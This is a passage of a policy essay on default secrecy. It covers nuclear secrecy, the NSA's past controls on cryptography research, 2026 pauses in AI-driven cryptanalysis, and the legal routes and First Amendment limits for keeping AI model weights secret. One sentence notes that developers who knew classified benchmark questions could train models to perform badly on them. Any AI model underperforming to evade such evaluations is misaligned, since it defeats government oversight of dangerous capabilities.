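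Even if openness sped up American research, the comparison leaves out how much it helped rivals. A country can increase its lead by publishing if its companies use the results better than foreign ones do. That is plausible for transistors but much less so for a bomb design, which has no civilian market and which a rival might need to use only once.

The task force thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information, mostly by leaving research and early development open. But it still wanted to protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, especially just before a weapon entered service. These details are also the hardest for a rival to work out from published science.

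It said that secrecy works best against "restrained friends or against incompetents", and that neither is a serious threat. That was reasonable in 1970, when the Pentagon's main concern was the Soviet Union. The argument is less convincing for terrorist groups, which might be incompetent by the standards of a national laboratory and still be dangerous. Selden, one of the Livermore designers, later said that such a group could build a bomb if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

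### How much delay secrecy caused

The available estimates suggest that secrecy can delay a capable, determined state by a few months to about five years. The low end comes from the Soviet case and the high end from the task force's guess. The Livermore experiment falls within this range, since its designers needed less than three years. Secrecy may well work better against weaker states or terrorist groups, but nobody has produced a similar estimate for them.

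It is hard to separate this delay from the effect of controls on materials, because a country needs both a design and the material to make a bomb. Suppose that finding a workable design takes D years and producing the material takes M years, and that a country works on both at once. Leaving aside the time needed for assembly:

time to first bomb = the larger of D and M

If D is 3 and M is 6, the country needs six years, even if stealing the design reduces D to 1. Keeping the design secret would add to the delay only if it raised D above 6. This may be why some historians estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a modest amount of time. If a shortage of uranium was holding up the Soviet program, a finished design could not have brought the test forward by much.

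For a terrorist group that had already stolen enough material, M would be close to zero. The main remaining obstacles would be the design and the skill to build it, so keeping the design secret could matter a great deal.

Few historical cases allow the two effects to be measured separately. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has controlled both information and materials, and most countries that lacked the secrets also lacked the plants. Some secrets also concern how to make the material, so hiding a centrifuge design increases M. Even a perfect record of which countries obtained enriched uranium, and when, would therefore not show how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from guarding the material and restricting equipment.

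## How default secrecy was tried on cryptography, from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, requires no material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. Someone who learns a new way to break a code can try it on computers sold everywhere, so a government that wants to keep the method from a rival has to rely almost entirely on secrecy. Cryptography is also the main field outside nuclear energy in which American officials have tried to control research that private people produced on their own.

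The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects those of the US government. It worked in near-total obscurity until the 1970s, when businesses began to need codes for their computer networks and university researchers began to publish new ones.

According to the House Committee on Government Operations, which examined the dispute in 1980, NSA officials worried that foreign governments might learn from American papers that their codes were weak and switch to ones the NSA could not break. They also worried that an academic might publish a principle used in the American government's own code machines, which would help an adversary attack those machines.

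Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, thought strong public codes would cause only a small loss of intelligence. He cited an estimate by the writer David Kahn that the NSA could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. Hellman also argued that the United States, as the most computerized country, had the most to gain from such codes. Kahn's figure was an outsider's guess, and the 4 percent could have included the most valuable messages. But weak public codes would also have exposed American companies to foreign spies.

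### Powers that no law gave the NSA

In June 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that only the NSA could legally pay for work on cryptography. Fred Weingarten, a foundation official, said he would hold up new grants in the field until he knew whether this was true. The foundation's lawyers replied six days later that they could find no such law.

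Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. When he told them he had checked and found no directive that covered research, they dropped the subject, except for an offhand remark that they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to let NSA staff comment on the technical quality of research proposals, but Weingarten would not accept secret objections. Three weeks later an NSA official thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants, although it had not agreed to do so.

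That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society, threatening researchers with prosecution under the export laws if they discussed their work. The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that he had acted on his own, but researchers could hardly have known that when they decided whether to give a talk.

The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. But it warned that regulations or agreements might give them that status if Congress did nothing.

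### Secrecy orders on two private inventions

The NSA did have power over inventors who applied for patents. In April 1978 it had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist whose device used a cipher to protect computers from intruders. After newspapers reported the case, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, had senior staff review the order. They found it unjustified because the material had already been published.

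Inman blamed middle managers for the Davida order, but he personally approved another that year, on a radio voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three partners. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device needed to be secret, and Inman told the journal *Science* that in such cases he preferred to "err on the side of national security". The president's current order on classification requires officials to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

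Neither order lasted long. By March 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six on inventions more than 40 years old and one on an invention from 1967. It had lifted 62 in a single year, and a board of senior employees now had to approve any new one. This is a better record than most agencies with secrecy orders have, though some of the improvement came only after two public embarrassments.

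The orders also did not cover much of the work that concerned the NSA, because they applied only to people who sought patents. Inman conceded that an order would not have been considered if Davida had simply published in a journal. The government did not need orders for its own best inventions. It never filed patent applications for some of the cipher machines its employees designed, and Congress later paid several of the inventors for the income they had given up.

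### Inman's case for control

In 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He indicated that he wanted authority over cryptography like the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over nuclear information. The authority he wanted would have extended to research with no government connection.

Inman explained his reasons in a speech in January 1979. He said the NSA could read some foreign codes only because their users did not know how to make better ones. If American academics worked on the same problems and published the answers, they would eventually repeat some of the agency's successes, and the foreign users would improve their codes. Inman said he could not give details without revealing secrets.

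The controls he proposed were much narrower than those in the Atomic Energy Act. They would cover only a central core of information likely to have a discernible effect on national security, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would have to prove its case, get a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. The Atomic Energy Act requires none of these steps before information becomes secret.

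In March 1980 Inman told the House committee that none of the ideas academics had published so far were new to the government, but that he worried more about what they might discover over the next ten years. The committee observed that nobody could verify his claim about the published ideas. Even if it was true, it did not clearly help his argument, because Soviet codebreakers might also have had the ideas that American codebreakers had reached years earlier.

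Davida, who testified alongside Inman, said that officials could not control applications without also controlling theory, because new microprocessors let people turn an abstract method into a working machine almost overnight. He was arguing against control, but his point also suggests that a published code is more useful to a foreign government than a published bomb design. A Commerce Department study that year found that printed technical data was usually a poor way to transfer technology unless its providers also worked with the recipients. Cryptography is probably an exception, since much less of the knowledge is tacit.

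Inman accepted that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas". He did not think any system would work unless researchers agreed to it.

### Voluntary review before publication

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group to look for such an agreement. The group first met in March 1980, and its members included Davida and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

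Because the NSA could not show the group its evidence, Schwartz asked the other members to assume that public cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. In May the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint on that assumption, but did not decide whether to recommend one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew much about cryptography and that some had consulted for the NSA.

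The House committee gave a reason to be wary of such claims. During the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, the government gave a judge a sealed message from the NSA's director as an example of the damage that publication would do. The message contained a decoded North Vietnamese order, and officials said printing the order would reveal that the United States could read such messages. A *Washington Post* reporter then found the same text in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had published in 1968.

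By October 1980 the group had a draft scheme, which worked as follows:

- authors and publishers would be asked to send the NSA any paper containing certain narrowly defined information;
- if NSA staff had no objection, or the author resolved it, publication would go ahead;
- if they disagreed, five people with security clearances would study the paper, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser;
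- those five would advise the director on whether the government should try to stop publication, and strict time limits would apply throughout.

The draft described this as "largely, but not completely, voluntary". An author could refuse to submit a paper, but submitting one might give the government evidence for an injunction.

The legal basis for an injunction was doubtful. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought a narrower review might be lawful if it had precise rules and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with them about the export rules. As of mid-September 1980, the public members of the study group still had not received the lawyers' opinion.

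The NSA was also trying to gain influence by funding research. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not pay for parts of his proposed work, calling it an "interagency matter". Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money, because he did not know what would happen if it wanted to classify his results. The House committee recommended that the foundation stop the NSA from intervening in the foundation's cryptography grants on national security grounds.

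The study group endorsed voluntary review in February 1981, over Davida's dissent, and the NSA put it into practice. The scheme worked only if everyone who held a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer, who put it on the internet.

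### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had clearer authority over exports. By 1980 the State Department's list of military goods included encryption devices, even those built to a federal standard meant for ordinary business use. Exports of such devices totaled only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

By the 1990s encryption was a normal part of commercial software, but the government generally let American companies export mass-market programs only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone guessing a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many to try as with a 40-bit key. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given users strong encryption while the government kept a way to obtain their keys, but few people bought it.

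These controls became hard to defend because foreign companies sold strong encryption and people around the world could copy free programs such as Pretty Good Privacy, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. American companies complained of lost sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption to grow. Lawsuits, including *Bernstein v. Department of State*, also challenged the rules. At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In January 2000, it let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review.

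The failure of these controls is strong evidence that a government cannot contain a technology that people elsewhere already have and want to use. It is weaker evidence that a government cannot contain an unpublished discovery that only a few laboratories have made, which was the situation in 2026.

### What AI companies found in 2026

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

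The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA also wanted the companies to confine later research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The best account of the pauses is a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two anonymous sources. One said Anthropic had been holding off since October. Both said Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. OpenAI also paused, though the story gives no exact date. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

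A pause in research goes further than secrecy because it prevents the discoveries themselves. This leaves spies with nothing new to steal, but it also keeps everyone from learning which codes need replacing. The fear of Chinese theft could also have justified better protection for the companies' computers, which would have let the research continue.

### The public warning and the companies' statement

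On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

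The agencies urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Technology companies supported the call, PBS News reported in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). VandeHei found that the warning had come sooner than even the AI companies expected.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed and no software update could simply remove them. The companies said the findings did not affect the federal post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously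 planned.

This is consistent with VandeHei's report that nobody had broken encryption, because a weakness can reduce the work needed to break a code and still leave it impractical to break.

The companies had restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also consulted officials about "what to disclose and when". They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The statement did not mention a pause or name any affected algorithm.

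Naming one would be risky because an attacker who knew which mathematics was weak would know where to look. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* similarly helped confirm the hydrogen bomb's design. The December announcements revealed less than that lawsuit did, but every rival laboratory learned from them that an AI model could find such weaknesses.

The silence also did harm, because the statement did not say whether it affected elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind the signatures that Bitcoin's owners use to authorize payments. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value after the warning, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Some owners may have sold because they feared a flaw that does not affect them.

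Secrecy has a clearer purpose here than it did for the academic papers of the 1970s, because it gives people time to replace the weak codes. Once they have, the secret will be of little use to an attacker except for reading old recorded messages. A delay of a year or two could therefore be worthwhile, even if rivals eventually find the same flaws.

### The rules the NSA proposed

Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering longer-lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant findings in AI-assisted codebreaking first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in codes. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they were strengthening their safeguards against such uses.

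A first look would resemble the review of papers the study group discussed in 1980. A clearance requirement would go much further, because it would limit who may do the research at all. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do secret government work, but Reuters noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether it meant them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It is unclear, for example, whether they would cover a university mathematician using a commercial model. Neither the president's order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act covers private research on codes, so a binding rule would need some other legal basis.

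The pauses did not need one, since the NSA had asked for them. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise asked four companies to end their centrifuge research in the 1960s, and they did. Requests work well when only a few companies can do the research and all of them want good relations with the government. They would work less well if cheaper models let thousands of people do the same research.

### Whether the government can control this research

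Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast on December 6. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine "who sees what when". His company depends on the government's goodwill, but his reasoning does not depend on that. A flaw in widely used encryption could expose banks, hospitals and the government, and a company has no special right to decide how the public should learn of it. Altman also described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not endorsing secrecy for AI research in general.

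Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies would benefit if officials accepted this argument, but two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

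Soghoian is probably right about the long run. But the government may need only enough time to replace the vulnerable codes, not a monopoly, and his argument does not rule that out. How much time it has depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If they are also only 90 days behind in finding flaws in codes, secrecy would not last long enough for most organizations to switch to new ones.

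Soghoian also doubted that the NSA should decide, since "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could have a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired. In this case it publicly urged everyone to switch codes, which suggests that it put protection first. But under a permanent first-look rule, outsiders would not know about findings that the agency kept to itself.

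The reported harms of the pause come from Reuters' two anonymous sources, so readers cannot tell whether the sources have an interest in ending it. One said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. That would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead, though the pause affected only cryptography and the company could still improve its models in other ways. The same source complained that leading American companies had almost stopped working on cryptography just when people were most worried about old codes.

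The other source said that classification might bar some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work. American AI companies employ researchers from many countries, so a clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions or assign the most important research to American staff.

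## Existing and proposed ways to make AI weights secret by default

A rule that made AI weights secret would need a legal basis, as the NSA's proposed rules on cryptography did. Officials already have several powers that apply to some weights in some circumstances, and in June 2026 they used one to make a company withdraw its two best models.

| Route | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Where it stops |
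|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Unreleased nuclear information that someone can get out of the weights | Anyone who passes it on with the required intent or knowledge | Dangers unrelated to nuclear weapons, materials or energy |
| President's order on classification | An official's decision, or training on classified data | Officials, contractors and others who accept its conditions | Weights that a company made with its own money and data |
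| Export controls | Sending a controlled item abroad or giving it to a foreign national | Exporters | Sharing among Americans, and most published material |
| Unpublished federal review | A score above a classified threshold | Companies that agree to take part | Companies that refuse |
| A new statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Whomever Congress names | The Constitution |

### Weights that hold nuclear secrets

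In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already make some weights secret. They say a developer may be communicating Restricted Data if its model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb. They think this is true even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources, because the government used a similar theory against *The Progressive*.

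They then apply the argument to the weights, which may be born secret from the moment training embeds nuclear secrets in the model in a form the public can retrieve. Perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be born secret, though they would be hard to separate from the rest.

Zhang and Henderson argue that whether a model's weights are secret depends heavily on whether the developer publishes them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter the answers. If the filter works, the weights might not be secret even if the model's unfiltered outputs are. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so the developer can't reliably stop users from getting the secret information.

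This distinction fits the Act's offenses better than its definition of a secret. Under the Act, a physicist's unpublished bomb design is Restricted Data even if the physicist never shares it. By the same logic, weights that hold a bomb design would be Restricted Data on a company's own servers, with or without a filter. The filter matters because it stops the company from communicating the secret, which can be a crime.

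It is also hard to say when weights "hold" a secret. A model might have memorized a design from its training data, or it might be able to work one out when asked, as a capable physicist could. The Act covers data and does not mention the ability to produce it. A tester's success in extracting a secret will also depend on the tester's skill and on what other tools the model can use. Zhang and Henderson accept that AI systems that can do their own research raise a separate question about when a combination of facts becomes classified.

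Prosecutors would still have to prove that a developer had the state of mind the Act requires, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could be used as evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that posed real risks involving nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson also think that once Judge Warren had found the article in the *Progressive* case harmful, he more or less assumed the magazine had reason to expect harm.

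They see a "high chance" that courts would hold developers liable for such outputs. That seems too confident, because it relies heavily on one trial judge's preliminary ruling in a case with no criminal charges. If they are right, though, the law would discourage developers from looking for nuclear risks, since a company that tested its model and published a warning would be easier to prosecute than one that did neither.

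Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for this problem. A few large companies can resolve questions with officials privately, but smaller ones need a formal process. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. However courts read the Act, it would not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could be used for hacking or biological weapons.

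### Private weights and the president's order

The president's order on classification covers many more subjects than the Atomic Energy Act, but it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or had produced. It does not cover weights that a company develops privately.

Having a copy of a company's model for testing probably does not let a government agency classify the company's original. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, in The Decoder, reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards. But the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and an agency that borrows a model did not originate it.

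The agency can classify its test questions, scores and descriptions of flaws because they are the government's own information. Company employees with clearances could then know about a weakness in their product but be unable to discuss it publicly. If the company used classified test material to retrain the model, the new weights might become classified too.

*Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The public can therefore use a model without seeing the government's findings about it.

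A company could also agree by contract to treat its weights as secret, as nuclear companies did in "no-fund" contracts with the Atomic Energy Commission. Without such an agreement, rewriting the president's order would not help much, because the order covers only the government's own information.

### Export controls

Export controls bind private companies. They apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad or gives it to a foreign national, even inside the United States, but not when Americans share it with one another.

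In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This was the closest the United States had come to a default rule for weights, because the amount of computing triggered the requirement without any official having to find that a particular model was dangerous.

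The rule exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department's explanation that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted nearly all models made by retraining open ones. This was rather odd, since a company needed permission to send its weights to one foreign partner but could post them online for everyone. The exemption made sense only if companies would keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, or if open models were too weak to matter.

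The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

**The withdrawal of June 2026.** The government's next major use of export controls on AI models targeted one company, Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws. The company's tests had found weaknesses in every operating system and browser, according to Forrest's *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organizations so that they could protect their systems. On June 9 it released two successors. Claude Fable 5 was for general customers and refused certain requests or passed them to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 went to selected organizations.

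On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order also applied to some of Anthropic's employees, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

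The government cited concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the two sides disagreed about a way around the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests another motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of its models. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

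Customers sent questions to the two models and got answers, but the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic used. The department therefore had to treat using a model as an export, which is much broader than treating a copy of the weights as one. The directive stopped a service to customers without making any information secret. It was closer to a clearance rule for foreign employees who worked on the models, because it made their access depend on nationality.

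Both models returned on July 1, less than three weeks later. The episode showed that the government could withdraw a closed model from the public in a day without classifying anything. It could not have done the same with an open-weight model, because users would have kept their copies. Forrest makes a similar point about orders issued after a release. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) also says that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

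Critics objected to the method as well as the result. One opinion piece in Transformer criticized the lack of rules on how the government could turn a model off and what evidence it needed. The other called the result an arbitrary licensing system that operated after the fact. Neither objected to oversight itself, and the second noted that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

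### Review under unpublished rules

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, his Executive Order 14409 lets the government test powerful new models for up to 30 days before developers give them to other trusted partners. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

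The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the detailed framework for these reviews but would not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the arrangement as licensing in practice. It was still unclear which models the arrangement covered, who could read the framework, and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

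There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmarks. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government might learn which abilities American officials feared most. But a developer who hasn't seen the threshold can't tell whether a model is above it, a problem nuclear researchers also had in the 1950s.

The NSA plays a large part in these reviews. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. VandeHei wrote in December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. According to VandeHei, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

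VandeHei names no source for this claim and does not say which models were involved. The total may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. The claim is therefore weak evidence that the government has blocked models unknown to the public, though the NSA's involvement in testing is well established.

Companies can legally decline to take part, but after June 12 any developer had reason to wonder whether refusing would bring an export directive. If companies feel unable to refuse, the review works much like default secrecy for the most capable models, because they stay private until officials are satisfied. It is still narrower than classification, since the order limits the preview to 30 days and does not restrict which employees may see the weights or stop researchers from publishing their methods.

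The review also applies only when a company plans to release a model. A company that kept its strongest model for its own use might never have to show it to anyone. To close this gap, the America First Policy Institute wants to require companies to disclose any system that matches or exceeds their best existing one, whatever its stage of development. The requirement would apply at creation rather than release, as in the Atomic Energy Act, but the company would have to report the system to the government, not keep it secret.

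### Congress and a nuclear-style statute

In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) makes the most detailed legal case for copying the nuclear model. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, supervised the project. The institute calls the paper a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

The paper examines licensing and classification, two powers that are easy to confuse. A licensing law would require a company to get approval before it released a model or sold access to it, but the company could still publish every detail of how it built the model. A classification law would make certain AI research secret, possibly from its creation, and everyone who knew about it would have to keep it secret. Such a law might prevent a researcher from describing a training method even if nobody ever used it to build anything.

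Mark argues that the government needs authorization from Congress for either power. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies must point to clear authorization from Congress before they settle questions of great economic or political importance, and regulating advanced AI is surely one. In 2024 it also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. The Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in wartime or an emergency, would be a poor substitute. The government can use it to make companies serve the government first, but its purpose is to increase the supply of scarce things, and model weights aren't scarce because anyone with the file can copy them.

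Later events have made this argument less relevant. In 2026 the administration combined requests with existing export powers to obtain reviews, a withdrawal and a pause in cryptography research without a new statute. Mark may still be right about the law, since a court could find that an agency had exceeded its authority. But companies that depend on the government's goodwill may never sue.

Even with a statute, ordinary procedure might be too slow. By Mark's account, a major new regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more in final review. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the regulation. If the agency wanted to send companies a standard set of questions, it would need separate approval, which Mark says can take up to 208 days. The steps in the paper add up to 268 days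 when the final 60-day review is included.

Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and rules on military matters are already exempt from some of them. A born-secret law would avoid much of the delay, but Congress would have to define the category of secret weights before anyone knew what the models could do.

Mark accepts that enforcing secrecy on private AI research would lead to prior restraints. A classified label alone would not be a prior restraint, just as the label on the Pentagon Papers did not stop newspapers from printing them. The government would have to ask a court for an order and meet the demanding test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 2025 Mark thought meeting this test would require hard evidence, and that nobody had yet shown that AI could cause such harm.

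The evidence was stronger by late 2026, when a judge could consider a model that finds flaws in every major operating system. But this evidence shows what a model can do, and under the test, a judge must decide what will surely follow if a particular person publishes a particular thing. A research paper on training methods, for example, is several steps away from an attack on a power grid.

**Enforcement.** A nuclear program needs materials that few people can get, but people can share AI research and even begin developing AI systems on personal computers. Prosecuting a leaker can also reveal more secrets at trial, which is one reason agencies often deal with leaks quietly. Mark cites Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms in 2023, to show how easily an insider can get around the system. Teixeira had passed the government's screening,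 but a law on AI research would have to cover many people the government had never screened.

### Whether computer code is speech

Congress's power to make weights secret by default depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The three closest precedents come from lower courts, and two of them arose from the export controls on encryption.

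In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it. A trial judge ruled that both were speech. The ruling covered source code, which programmers write and read, and even object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

The appeals court also ruled for Bernstein but limited its decision to source code, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. The government settled before the rehearing, so the opinion has no legal force (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

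Other courts adopted its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, a different appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and any effect on expression was incidental.

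In *Corley*, the court recognized the code as speech but applied a looser test than the strictest constitutional one and let a ban on publishing the code stand. The ruling is a counterexample to the assertion in *The Open Weight Paradox* that courts have consistently protected code and that a ban on publishing it must therefore pass the strictest test.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights have a much weaker claim than source code. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea in it, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't interpret without running the model or analyzing it by computer. People share weights mainly so that machines can use them, which makes them more like object code.

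Rozenshtein argues that weights do not count as speech just because people learn a great deal from studying them. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If anything that teaches people about itself counted as expression, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act.

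Scientific data is a harder comparison, because nobody can read the raw output of a DNA sequencer either, yet a ban on publishing it would trouble most scientists. Rozenshtein replies that data mainly describes the world, while people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. This seems right for a customer who downloads a model to write software, but it is less convincing for researchers who exchange weights to check one another's experiments. A rule covering all weights would apply to those researchers too.

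Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions, since a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban a video game because its object code is unreadable. In 2024 Rozenshtein thought this would seldom matter, because most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. By October 2026 open-weight models were "surging in popularity", according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), so a ban would now affect many more users directly.

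Others argue that the First Amendment protects AI much more strongly. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. An argument published in Lawfare holds that language models are "pure speech", so laws aimed at them must pass the strictest constitutional test. A more skeptical Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, denies that a chatbot's answers are messages from one person to another, but accepts that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection.

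Barthold's argument about the right to receive information applies better to the June withdrawal than to a rule on weights. The withdrawal cut customers off from all output from the two models. A rule that kept weights private but let companies sell access would leave that output available. It would still interfere with people who need the weights themselves, such as those who want to run a model privately or retrain it.

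A narrow limit on distributing weights has a fair chance of surviving in court, especially if the government can show what a model does. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because researchers communicate through papers and source code. A born-secret law modeled on the nuclear one would restrict both weights and research, including the research with the strongest claim to protection.

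### Safeguards for a licensing law

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections. This caution is sensible because a law with these protections is more likely to survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and it would treat developers more fairly even if they don't.

Such protections could follow four requirements that Mark draws from earlier cases on licensing speech: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These would not be necessary if a court treated the law as a neutral limit on how people distribute models, but tests for instructions on building weapons depend on the content of a model's output.

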